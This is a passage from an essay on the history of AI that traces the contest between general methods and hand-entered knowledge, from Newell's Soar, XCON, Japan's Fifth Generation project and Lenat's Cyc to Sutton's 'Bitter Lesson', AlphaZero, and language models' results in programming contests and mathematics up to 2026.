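Newell wanted to explain the variety of methods by a single mechanism. In 1981 he planned a small system to help teach an introductory course, partly as an excuse to learn the programming language Lisp. He soon recruited John Laird. According to Laird and Paul Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind*, the work developed into Soar, originally called SOR after "state, operator and result". In the summer of 1983, Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom decided to base their research on Soar.

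Soar treats every task as a search in a problem space. Its long-term knowledge consists of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then do this". Before each decision, all the rules whose conditions hold take effect at once. They can propose an operator, reject it, or rate it better or worse than another. A fixed procedure then combines these preferences to choose an operator.

This arrangement was Laird and Newell's universal weak method, and nobody had to program the individual methods into it. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) illustrate this with the Eight Puzzle, which involves sliding eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame with one empty space. If Soar has only the rules for legal moves, it searches exhaustively, trying one move, then the moves that could follow it, and so on. If someone adds a rule that scores each position, Soar uses hill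 climbing instead, choosing moves that improve the score.

Soar's rules often do not determine a choice. They may suggest nothing new, leave several options tied, rate two options as each better than the other, or reject every option. Soar treats each of these cases as an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. It can use all its abilities on the subgoal, which may lead to further impasses and subgoals. Soar's subgoals come from gaps or contradictions in its knowledge, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon had to specify the types of goal in GPS in advance.

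### Chunking

Soar learns by a single mechanism called chunking. The term comes from psychology, where a chunk is a familiar pattern that a person remembers as one unit, as a reader remembers a word without storing each letter separately. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom used the idea to explain a regularity in how people improve with practice. The time T that a task takes falls with the number of attempts N roughly as:

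T = B × N^(−a)

B is the time for the first attempt, and a depends on the task. If a is 0.5, a person has to practise four times as much to halve the time. Newell and Rosenbloom suggested that people speed up by learning larger and larger patterns, and that progress slows because the larger patterns come up less often.

In Soar, a chunk is a new rule that replaces the work of a subgoal. After resolving an impasse, Soar traces which features of the original situation its rules tested. These features become the conditions of the new rule, and the subgoal's result becomes its action. When a later situation has the same features, the rule applies immediately and the impasse does not occur, even if the situation differs in features that the rules did not test.

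Laird and colleagues chose this simple mechanism to find out whether one way of learning would be enough if it worked closely with a good problem solver. John Anderson's ACT*, another general theory of the mind, had six ways to learn.

### An experiment with the Eight Puzzle

The Eight Puzzle was a demanding test because, like Rubik's Cube, it is poorly suited to means-ends analysis. Once tiles 1 and 2 are in place, a player usually has to move tile 2 again to get tile 3 in. Korf had solved this puzzle too, using fixed sequences of moves called macros. He had used one special program to find them and another to apply them, and his table for the puzzle contained 35 macros.

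Without changing the architecture, Laird and colleagues gave Soar the same subgoals in the same order, starting with the empty space and then taking one tile after another. Soar learned each macro as a set of rules for choosing each move, and it could use parts of one macro in another. The table gives the number of rules Soar would need for the whole puzzle, depending on how much the macros share.

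| What the macros can share | Rules needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 230 |
| Nothing, but Soar never reverses its last move | 170 |
| Also the same final moves | 112 |
| Also patterns that are rotations or reflections, for the same tile | 83 |
| Also similar patterns for different tiles | 61 |

They ran only the last version and worked out the other figures by hand. In that version, Soar learned all 61 rules from three carefully chosen trials. Nobody had written a special procedure to recognise rotations or reflections. The rules carried over because Soar had examined only the tiles' positions relative to each other and to their destinations.

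People gave Soar a lot of help, however. They supplied the subgoals and described the frame by listing which cells were next to each other. Without that description, the rules would not have transferred as well. Soar was too slow to find eight of the macros, which required searching at least eight moves ahead. To complete the table, a user told it which move to evaluate first at each choice, and Soar checked that the move worked. Korf's program had found its macros without such guidance. Laird and colleagues attributed the difference partly to a trade-off between the speed of Korf's program and the generality of Soar, and partly to their own slow software.

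The result was still an advance on Ernst and Newell's experiment with eleven tasks. Like GPS, Soar had a fixed core, but a person could add knowledge about a task in the same form as everything else, and the program could learn more. As Laird and colleagues acknowledged, it could not yet invent a new problem space or representation, so people still had to do most of that work.

### Expert knowledge from general knowledge

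John McDermott, who had built R1, an expert system for configuring computers, teased the Soar researchers until they agreed to try his task. They rebuilt part of R1 in Soar. R1-Soar could start with general knowledge about how to configure a computer, which was slow to use, and chunking turned that knowledge into fast, specific rules.

In R1-Soar, a general method produced some of the specialist rules from more basic knowledge, which weakens the contrast between general methods and specialist knowledge. DENDRAL's Planning Rule Generator had done much the same for chemistry, but it was a separate program written for that purpose. Someone still had to give R1-Soar the basic knowledge, so it shows that a general method can make knowledge easier to use, but not that the method can replace knowledge.

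### When learning slows a program down

Chunking reduces the number of decisions Soar has to make, but each decision can take longer. Before a rule can take effect, Soar has to find facts that satisfy all its conditions together. There may be many combinations to check, so the combinatorial explosion can move from choosing operators to matching a rule's conditions. Suppose a learned rule looks for a path through five connected rooms, and every room leads to four others. Once the first room is fixed, there are up to 4^4, or 256, paths to check. With ten rooms, there are up to 262,144.

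Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom studied these "expensive chunks" and found that some took more time than they saved. In 1990 they proposed limiting the form of Soar's descriptions so that each condition could match in only one way. This prevents the explosion within a rule, but it brings back the trade-off between generality and power, because some rules become less general and Soar may have to learn many specific rules in place of one broad one.

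The number of rules was less of a problem. Robert Doorenbos built Dispatcher-Soar, which handled messages and learned more than 10,000 rules. *In Pursuit of Mind* reports that for some applications the time needed to match rules did not increase even after a program had learned tens of thousands of them. A large store of knowledge therefore need not slow a general system down if each rule is quick to check.

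### The case for unified theories

Newell presented Soar as a theory of the human mind in lectures at Harvard in 1987 and in his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). He had complained since the 1970s that psychologists studied one small phenomenon after another without fitting the results together. His main argument for a unified theory was that one mind produces everything a person does. Memory, language and problem solving must work together, so a theory of one should be consistent with what is known about the others. He also argued that facts from many areas would narrow down the possible theories much more than facts from one. In 1990, Minsky blamed the limitations of machine intelligence largely on the search for "unified theories".

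Their disagreement was partly about which level to describe. Newell expected thinking to involve more than one method, and Soar could use many. He thought that people share an architecture and that their knowledge accounts for most of the variety in their thinking. Minsky thought that the architecture itself was varied, with different parts of the mind needing different representations and different ways to learn. Soar's single form of rule and single way to learn were therefore a direct test of Newell's position.

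Newell presented Soar as one candidate for a unified theory, not as the final one. He compared unified theories to high jumpers, who have to clear a certain height just to qualify, and thought both ACT* and Soar had qualified. He wanted each theory to try to match what the others did well. Soar had obvious weaknesses, including little ability at that time to interact with its surroundings.

By 1992 researchers had used Soar to build programs for designing algorithms, understanding language, solving syllogisms, modelling how children come to understand number, and planning the movement of railway wagons. Newell and a student also returned to puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT and used Soar to model people's behaviour more accurately than GPS had allowed. These tasks covered a much wider range than GPS ever did and were often harder. But researchers wrote new rules for each program, and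 no single version of Soar could do all these things, so the list shows only that the architecture was general.

*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, a critical review from 1995, acknowledged an impressive body of research but judged that the psychological theory was not specified precisely enough and did not stand up to close empirical testing. According to WordDisk's *Unified theory of cognition*, Simon, Newell's oldest collaborator, preferred to build separate programs that each explained a limited range of behaviour, and considered this a sufficient basis for generalising.

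A more immediate difficulty for Soar's users was the work of adding a new task. Newell and Gregg Yost developed TAQL, a language for describing states and operators without writing the underlying rules. With it, Yost built some expert systems at least as quickly as developers who used subject-specific tools. But a person still had to understand the subject and enter the knowledge.

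## The bet on knowledge: expert systems, the Fifth Generation and Cyc

In the 1980s, companies and governments invested heavily in systems based on the knowledge principle, the claim that high competence comes mainly from specific knowledge. Early expert systems such as DENDRAL and MYCIN had been university research projects, but the new ones had to earn money in industry. The Japanese government funded computers designed to process knowledge. In the United States, Douglas Lenat began entering common-sense knowledge into a program by hand, hoping that it would eventually have enough to learn the rest by reading.

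### XCON at Digital Equipment

The best-known commercial success was John McDermott's program R1, which the Soar researchers later partly rebuilt. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) called it XCON and used it to check orders for its VAX-11 computers. A typical machine had about 90 components, and the program's database described some 4,000 parts. Some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that would not work together. Before XCON, technical editors checked every order, which held up production.

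XCON starts from the customer's order, applies the rules whose conditions are met, and adds to the configuration until it is complete. For example, when the program has chosen the next module to place in a box, one rule makes it check whether there is enough panel space. XCON was DEC's fourth attempt to automate the job, according to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986). The earlier attempts used conventional programming, which made it hard to see how the parts of the program interacted or to add new knowledge.

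McDermott's group delivered a version with about 750 rules in 1980. It still made mistakes, and DEC almost cancelled the project three times because the term "expert system" had led people to expect an instant expert. By 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work, the program had about 3,500 rules. Nearly half of the added rules refined the program's existing knowledge. Most of the others covered new types of computer or extended the task, for instance to laying out cables.

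By then XCON configured over 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and saved an estimated $25 million a year. The University of Auckland gives DEC's own figure as about $40 million. The savings are hard to measure because they depend on how many mistakes people would have made without the program. Even the lower figure would have repaid 50 person-years of work many times over.

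### The limits of expert systems

XCON was expensive to maintain. In *R1 and Beyond*, Stephen Polit of DEC wrote that maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. The DEC engineers who took XCON over knew little about AI and needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage it. DEC then set up a 14-week course for future maintainers, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1987 the program had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. DEC began to rewrite the program in a new language designed to make changes easier.

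Getting the rules from experts was also slow. When Xerox built Pride, a program to help design the paper paths in copiers, its developers found that no single expert knew enough. Bobrow and colleagues report that some engineers specialised in rollers and others in belts or vacuum systems. Some could produce a plausible design but not analyse whether it would work.

A third problem was brittleness, the tendency of a program to fail abruptly outside its subject. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. In another example, someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would see that the machine could still take large parts but that small ones might fall through. A typical scheduling program would have no rule about holes and no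 general knowledge of objects to use instead.

Connecting many expert systems could not solve the problem either. Each system simplified time, space and people's beliefs in whatever way suited its own task, so the systems' knowledge did not fit together. This was a serious difficulty for the "big switch" hypothesis.

### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, one of its outside evaluators, wrote in his *Report* (1992) that the project originally aimed to develop hardware and software for "knowledge information processing", which its planners expected to be the major use of computers in the following decade. It was also meant to show that Japan could do original research instead of exploiting knowledge from abroad. *A Retrospective and Prospects of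 the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project received ¥54 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

The project relied on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer answers a question by proving it. Suppose the facts are that Ann is Bea's mother and Bea is Carl's mother, and the rules are that a mother is a parent and that the mother of a parent is a grandmother. The computer can then prove that Ann is Carl's grandmother. Logic programming systems usually find such proofs with a restricted form of resolution, the general rule of inference that had been so inefficient for robot planning. The engineers first built machines that made one inference at a time, and then machines that made many in parallel.

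The Fifth Generation project was meant to use knowledge, but much of its effort went into faster general reasoning, which Minsky and Papert had called the power strategy. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the main argument against this strategy, which was that parallel processors, like any faster hardware, only slightly delay the combinatorial explosion, whereas knowledge can reduce the number of choices at every step.

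The project's own final assessment was that it had established the basic technologies for large-scale parallel knowledge processing and demonstrated them in a working prototype. Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, credited the project in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) with showing that logic could serve as a uniform and efficient basis for designing both machines and software. He was also impressed that some programs ran almost n times as fast on n processors, which nobody could have taken for granted.

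These were real engineering results, but Bibel and Shapiro both worked on logic and computing. Faster inference also does not show that a machine can do useful work. The project missed its larger aim, since the major applications of the 1990s ran on ordinary computers. The research phase ended in March 1993, and JIPDEC (1993), a Japanese computing organisation, planned to spend two more years promoting the results.

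### Why Lenat wanted a million pieces of common sense

American computer companies responded to the Japanese project by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Consortium (MCC), in Austin, Texas. In 1984 MCC funded Lenat's ten-year project Cyc, named after "encyclopedia".

Lenat had started with general methods. For his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, he wrote AM, a program that applied a few hundred rules of thumb to about 100 simple mathematical concepts to search for interesting new ones. It arrived at prime numbers, among other things, but then stopped finding anything worthwhile. His next program, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb. It designed fleets that won a naval war game tournament two years in a row, but it too stopped producing new ideas. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, but he concluded that the programs had too little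 knowledge of the world to keep learning.

Lenat and Feigenbaum turned this into a general argument. A program needs some minimum of knowledge before it can state a problem. Beyond that, each added piece helps more than the last until the program is as competent as an ordinary practitioner. For many narrow tasks, 50 to 1,000 rules are enough. To deal with the unexpected, however, a program must be able to fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects. They called this the breadth hypothesis and admitted that the evidence for it was weaker than for the knowledge principle.

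Lenat and Feigenbaum then compared three ways to acquire knowledge. People can enter it by hand at a fairly constant rate. A program can also learn from language or make its own discoveries, and both get faster as it learns more. For example, a reader who knows about death, news and old enemies can infer from "Napoleon died on St Helena. Wellington was saddened" that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. A program without that knowledge learns almost nothing from the text. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore proposed to enter knowledge by hand until reading became faster, let the program read until it had acquired what humanity knows, and then have it do its own research.

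The 1987 forecast was that fewer than a million frames, Minsky's term for structured descriptions of familiar things, would significantly improve performance. Entering them would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. A second decade of learning from language would produce a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by about 2007.

The figure of a million came from several estimates:

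- An encyclopedia has 30,000 articles, each needing about 30 frames, which makes 900,000.
- A person who stores four new items an hour for 200,000 hours, roughly from birth to age 21, has 800,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words in each of a few languages.

The first two estimates depend on guesses about frames per article and memories per hour, so the close agreement is less impressive than it looks. Lenat and Feigenbaum also mentioned two other methods, based on brain cells and mental images, that gave much larger numbers, but they were unsure what those numbers meant. The labour estimate was optimistic. At 2,000 working hours a year, 200 person-years allow 24 minutes for each of a million frames, but Lenat's team later found that each rule took about 80 minutes, including eliciting and testing it.

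Lenat and Feigenbaum judged the evidence overwhelming for the knowledge principle, moderate for the three stages, and only suggestive for the claim that the work could be done before 2000.

### Smith's objection

An expanded version of the paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991, together with *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, a critique by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith. Smith thought that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from broad claims about knowledge to the details of a database, skipping the difficult questions in between, such as what makes a stored statement mean anything to the system that contains it. He also objected that they treated intelligence as explicit statements and reasoning, whereas much of what people understand depends on their situation and on taking part in the world.

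Lenat and Feigenbaum had already given a partial answer in 1987, when they argued that a program did not need to see, move or feel as long as it had descriptions detailed enough to reason about people who did. Lenat also considered the emphasis on physical bodies somewhat mystical. More broadly, he argued that nobody could settle such questions in advance, so researchers should build a large knowledge base and see what happened. This was a reasonable way to test a claim about how much knowledge is enough, but it did not answer Smith's question about meaning, and it made the project's outcome even more important.

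### What Lenat's team built

Lenat's team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and wrote down what each author assumed readers already knew. An article might say, for example, that people burn coke to turn ore into metal, without mentioning that the metal is worth more than the coke and ore. The team generalised this into a rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than their materials.

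Each addition to Cyc could reveal another gap. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue, because the team had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts but not that a statue has to keep its shape. Many facts also hold only in certain contexts. "Ronald Reagan is president" is true of the United States in 1985 but not in 1995, so the team had to divide the knowledge base into thousands of contexts.

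Around 1990 Cyc's developers replaced the original frames with a logical language that could express more complicated ideas, such as what one person believes about another's intentions, but this made reasoning slower. They therefore added specialised reasoning programs, each fast on a particular kind of question. Cyc had two in 1986, about 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The most general one was so slow that the system ran faster without it, and in 2010 the team switched it off permanently.

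The team had to put a great deal of work into methods as well as facts. This is evidence against part of the 1987 argument, in which Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated new way of controlling a program's reasoning, because strategies are also knowledge.

### Did Cyc cross the threshold?

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that 100 person-years of labour had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-entered statements. This was close to the planned size for half the planned labour, but the plan had counted frames, which contain much more than statements. Cyc still could not continue learning on its own. The obituary *Douglas B. Lenat* gives final totals of more than 2,000 person-years and 25 million rules. Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc* gives 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million.

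| | Forecast in 1987 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Under a million frames | About a million statements by 1995, and 25 to 30 million in the end |
| Labour | About 200 person-years | About 100 by 1995, and over 2,000 in the end |
| Cost | About $50 million | About $200 million |
| Entry by hand | About ten years | Continued for decades |
| Learning by reading | The main source of knowledge in the second decade | Never replaced entry by hand |

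Lenat kept postponing the date by which he expected Cyc to learn on its own. In 1990 he still expected that around 1995 it would start learning by reading. In 1995 he expected this within ten years. In 2001 he forecast that Cyc would have 100 million statements by 2007, as many as a typical person knows, and that by 2011 it would have learned everything humanity knows. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use, but it was still not educating itself.

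Cyc's knowledge base had practical uses. In the 2000s, Lenat's company built a database about terrorism in which Cyc suggested interpretations of an analyst's English sentences and the analyst corrected them. With a little training, an analyst could enter up to 100 facts an hour. Lenat also said that a medical project for the Cleveland Clinic required 120,000 new statements, but that 95 per cent of the statements Cyc used to answer questions were already in the knowledge base. This supports the modest claim that general knowledge is reusable. The terrorism database also suggests that existing knowledge can speed up the entry of more, although people still had to check the result.

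Independent evidence about Cyc is scarce. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to using explicit symbols in AI, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Lenat's company released a small part of the system as OpenCyc in 2001 but withdrew it in 2017. Without public tests, outsiders could not tell whether Cyc did better than ordinary databases and expert systems on the same jobs.

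### Assessments since Lenat's death

Lenat died in 2023. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need to go beyond logic alone, though he had never managed to use Cyc himself. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, conceded that Cyc had not been a great success but expected it to seem more important in hindsight. Marcus was sympathetic to the project, having just written a paper with Lenat on what newer AI systems could learn from it. He argued that machines still needed to represent and reason about common sense, whatever method researchers used.

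Liu judged Cyc more harshly, concluding that it had failed and showed no evidence of general intelligence. Lenat's company was secretive, so it is hard to say exactly how much Cyc could do. But the central forecast, that Cyc would learn most of human knowledge by reading, clearly failed, because such a program would have been hard to keep secret.

Cyc's failure does not show that common sense is unimportant, or that a program cannot acquire it from text. Lenat and Feigenbaum had denied that learning could take a program to the point where reading became productive. Their list of wishful thoughts about simple routes to intelligence included "If only our neural net were big enough." Large neural networks later acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without a hand-entered knowledge base. They did this without bodies, which also counts against the stronger versions of Smith's objection.

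## The return of general methods, 1997 to 2026

While Lenat's team was still entering common sense into Cyc by hand, programs based on search and learning overtook knowledge-based ones in one subject after another. Richard Sutton, who had published a general theory of learning from successive predictions in 1988, argued from these results in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that across AI, search and learning, general methods that exploit growing computation, beat built-in human knowledge in the long run.

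### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton based the lesson on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which applies more computation to search and learning.

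His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If its cost halves every two years, the same money buys almost three times as much computation by the end of a three-year project, and a good set of hand-written rules may easily help more than that. After 20 years it buys about 1,000 times as much, which helps a program only if its method can use the extra computation.

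Sutton thought that knowledge and computation conflict in practice, though they need not, because researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, and built-in knowledge makes programs more complicated and harder to scale up. He also thought that the contents of a mind, such as its ideas of space and objects, are too complex for anyone to write down. He therefore argued that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering these contents, whereas Lenat had tried to write the contents themselves into Cyc.

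Sutton holds that a method must be general and must also keep improving as computation grows. GPS was general, but faster hardware would have done little to improve it. A program that learns can use extra computation to improve the judgments that guide its search.

### Chess, speech and vision

Sutton's first case was chess, where Deep Blue used massive search to beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The victory is good evidence for the value of computation but weak evidence for general methods, because Deep Blue was hardly a general system. It had special hardware, a scoring function with about 8,000 features, and an opening book prepared with grandmasters.

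Sutton described a 1970s competition in speech recognition that set programs using knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract against newer statistical programs that did much more computation. The statistical programs won, and over several decades statistical methods took over language processing. This account simplifies the early history. Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon program that met the sponsor's goals in 1976, used a great deal of linguistic knowledge, which its builders had compiled into one large network so that the program could search it efficiently.

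Computer vision researchers had written programs to look for edges, cylinders or other hand-designed features. By 2019, neural networks that learned their own features did much better. Sutton wrote that these networks had only a few ideas built in, chiefly convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image.

Sutton chose cases in which search and learning had won, and in most of them many things changed at once. Comparisons of a more general system with a more specialised one on the same task are a better test.

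### Go with and without human games

Go was another of Sutton's examples. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind in London, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves in a large collection of games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its designers had also programmed it to use some features of the board that Go players consider important.

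In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play with only the rules and the positions of the stones. It used one neural network both to suggest promising moves and to estimate who would win. A search explored the suggested moves and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which made the next search better. After three days the program beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

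The program's design had changed too, and DeepMind found that two improvements to the network each added about 600 rating points, so giving up human games accounts for only part of the 100 to 0 score. But learning by experience still led to stronger play when the design was the same. DeepMind trained a network of the new design on human games alone, and although it predicted human moves better, the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within a day.

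AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program with hand-written evaluation rules, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero owed its success to selective search. Simon had expected in 1957 that a chess champion would succeed this way. But AlphaZero had learned what to select, using thousands of specialised processors.

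The specialists responded by adopting machine learning. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 and removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in 2023, but they kept a search procedure highly tuned for chess.

AlphaZero was a general method, but it had to be trained separately for each game, and the network for chess could not play Go. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel raised this limitation, which he had heard from Toby Ord, and asked whether reinforcement learning could teach only one thing at a time. Sutton replied that the idea was completely general and that DeepMind had not tried to build one program for all the games.

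### How a language model gets its knowledge

Large language models came much closer to being a single system that could handle many subjects. They are neural networks, typically with billions of adjustable weights, that learn in two main stages.

In the first stage, the network learns to predict text. Developers divide the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, while a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Backpropagation then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. The network needs a fact about Peru to predict the last word of "The capital of Peru is Lima", and some mathematics to predict the next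 line of a proof. Developers don't enter this knowledge as separate statements, the way Lenat's team did.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. The model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer to a problem, and a test, such as running a program it has written, checks whether the answer is right. Training then makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to right answers. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), this training taught the company's o1 model to correct its errors, break complex tasks into manageable parts and try another approach when one failed.

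GPS also broke problems into parts and tried alternatives, but Newell, Shaw and Simon had programmed it to do so. For each new subject, someone had to supply the operators, the differences and the table connecting them. A language model learns from text and practice which steps are possible and which are useful.

### A programming contest with and without hand-made strategies

OpenAI's researchers compared a strategy that people had designed with one that a model had learned. In 2024 they entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It consisted of o1, further training on programming, and a strategy made for the contest. Contestants had ten hours for six problems and could submit 50 solutions to each. Every problem had several subtasks that earned points separately, so the strategy worked as follows:

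1. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It generated 256 test inputs, ran the programs on them, and grouped together the programs whose outputs all matched.
3. It ranked the groups, using a learned score and penalties for failed tests.
4. It submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask and taking the subtasks in turn.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, well below the gold medal threshold of about 360. Choosing 50 programs at random would have earned 156 on average, so the strategy helped. When the researchers raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, so the model had written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the strategy had not selected enough of them.

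The researchers later gave the same six problems to o3, o1's successor, without the contest strategy. The model wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem. The researchers submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computation, and it scored 396 points. During training, o3 had learned to check its work. It often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared the two programs' answers on small examples.

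The researchers also estimated how the systems would rate against human competitors on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a model without training in long reasoning | 808 |
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi without its test-time strategy | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi with its full strategy | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

The hand-made strategy added 407 points to o1-ioi, three times as much as the extra training on programming. This fits Sutton's observation that building in knowledge helps in the short term. A more thoroughly trained model then did better without the strategy, which fits his fourth observation.

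However, o3 had received much more reinforcement learning, and the version that took the IOI test had also learned from newer data. The researchers did not report how o3 would have done with the old strategy. The comparison therefore shows that a learned strategy could replace the hand-made one, but not that the hand-made one had become useless. The gains carried over to other work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1, also without a specialised strategy.

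Other researchers continued to design strategies by hand. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used grouping, ranking and a fixed order of submission to bring a freely available model, gpt-oss-120b, up to gold medal level on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a complete set of specialised steps for such contests, from selecting training problems to repeatedly correcting answers. Specialisation is still a practical way to improve a given model's results, though the next general model may surpass them.

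### The Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 and 2025

A similar change took place at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on the problems. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method to find proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 was used for the geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some problems. The two systems together solved four problems and earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

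In 2025 general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit.

The two years had different problems, so the difference in scores is weak evidence that the general models were better at mathematics. Google had also given its model extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some advice on Olympiad problems. The company Harmonic also solved five of the 2025 problems with a specialised system that wrote its proofs in Lean, so specialised systems had not reached their limit. The clearest advance was in generality, because the general models of 2025 did not need people to put each problem into a suitable representation, which GPS and the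 2024 systems had required.

### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a sheet of paper. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a grid, but the model found better arrangements. *OpenAI Solves Erdős Problem* (2026), an account by the software company NerdHeadz, describes the model as general-purpose.

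The model's approach also suggests generality. Nan (2026) reported in the Chinese news outlet The Paper that the model connected algebraic number theory with the geometry of points, which few mathematicians combine. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thought it succeeded because it persisted with ideas that people would have considered a waste of time. He also stressed that human researchers remained involved.

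OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September. In October it published results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 63 per cent of these results were full solutions and 27 per cent settled special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about as much computation as three hours of the company's most expensive chatbot service, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. About 42 per cent of the results came with complete proofs in Lean. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

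These results are strong evidence of generality within mathematics. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI reported that a single agent using an unreleased model had produced almost all of them, each from a single prompt. A person is therefore unlikely to have guided each proof. However, OpenAI published only ten of the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much mathematical advice the others contained.

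On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted it, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

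Claude is a general language model, but it did not work alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he directed the search, starting in a simpler area of mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises that the collaboration took months and doubts that current AI could have found the proof without such a talented mathematician. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a general model can contribute than of what it can do by itself. OpenAI's October results are more informative about the latter.

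### Human design in the networks

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had objected to Sutton's essay within a week, arguing in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity was as necessary as ever but was now applied elsewhere. People had designed convolution so that a network would recognise an object anywhere in an image. They also chose the other details of each network and how to train it, and they labelled millions of images to show it what to learn. Networks made strange mistakes where people had left something out. One network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although any driver knows that stop signs are red.

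Brooks was right that successful learning systems depend on careful human design. But convolution is a single assumption about images that helps a system recognise cats, tumours and road signs, whereas an expert system's rule about stop signs helps only with stop signs. A reader replied to Brooks that the trick is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.

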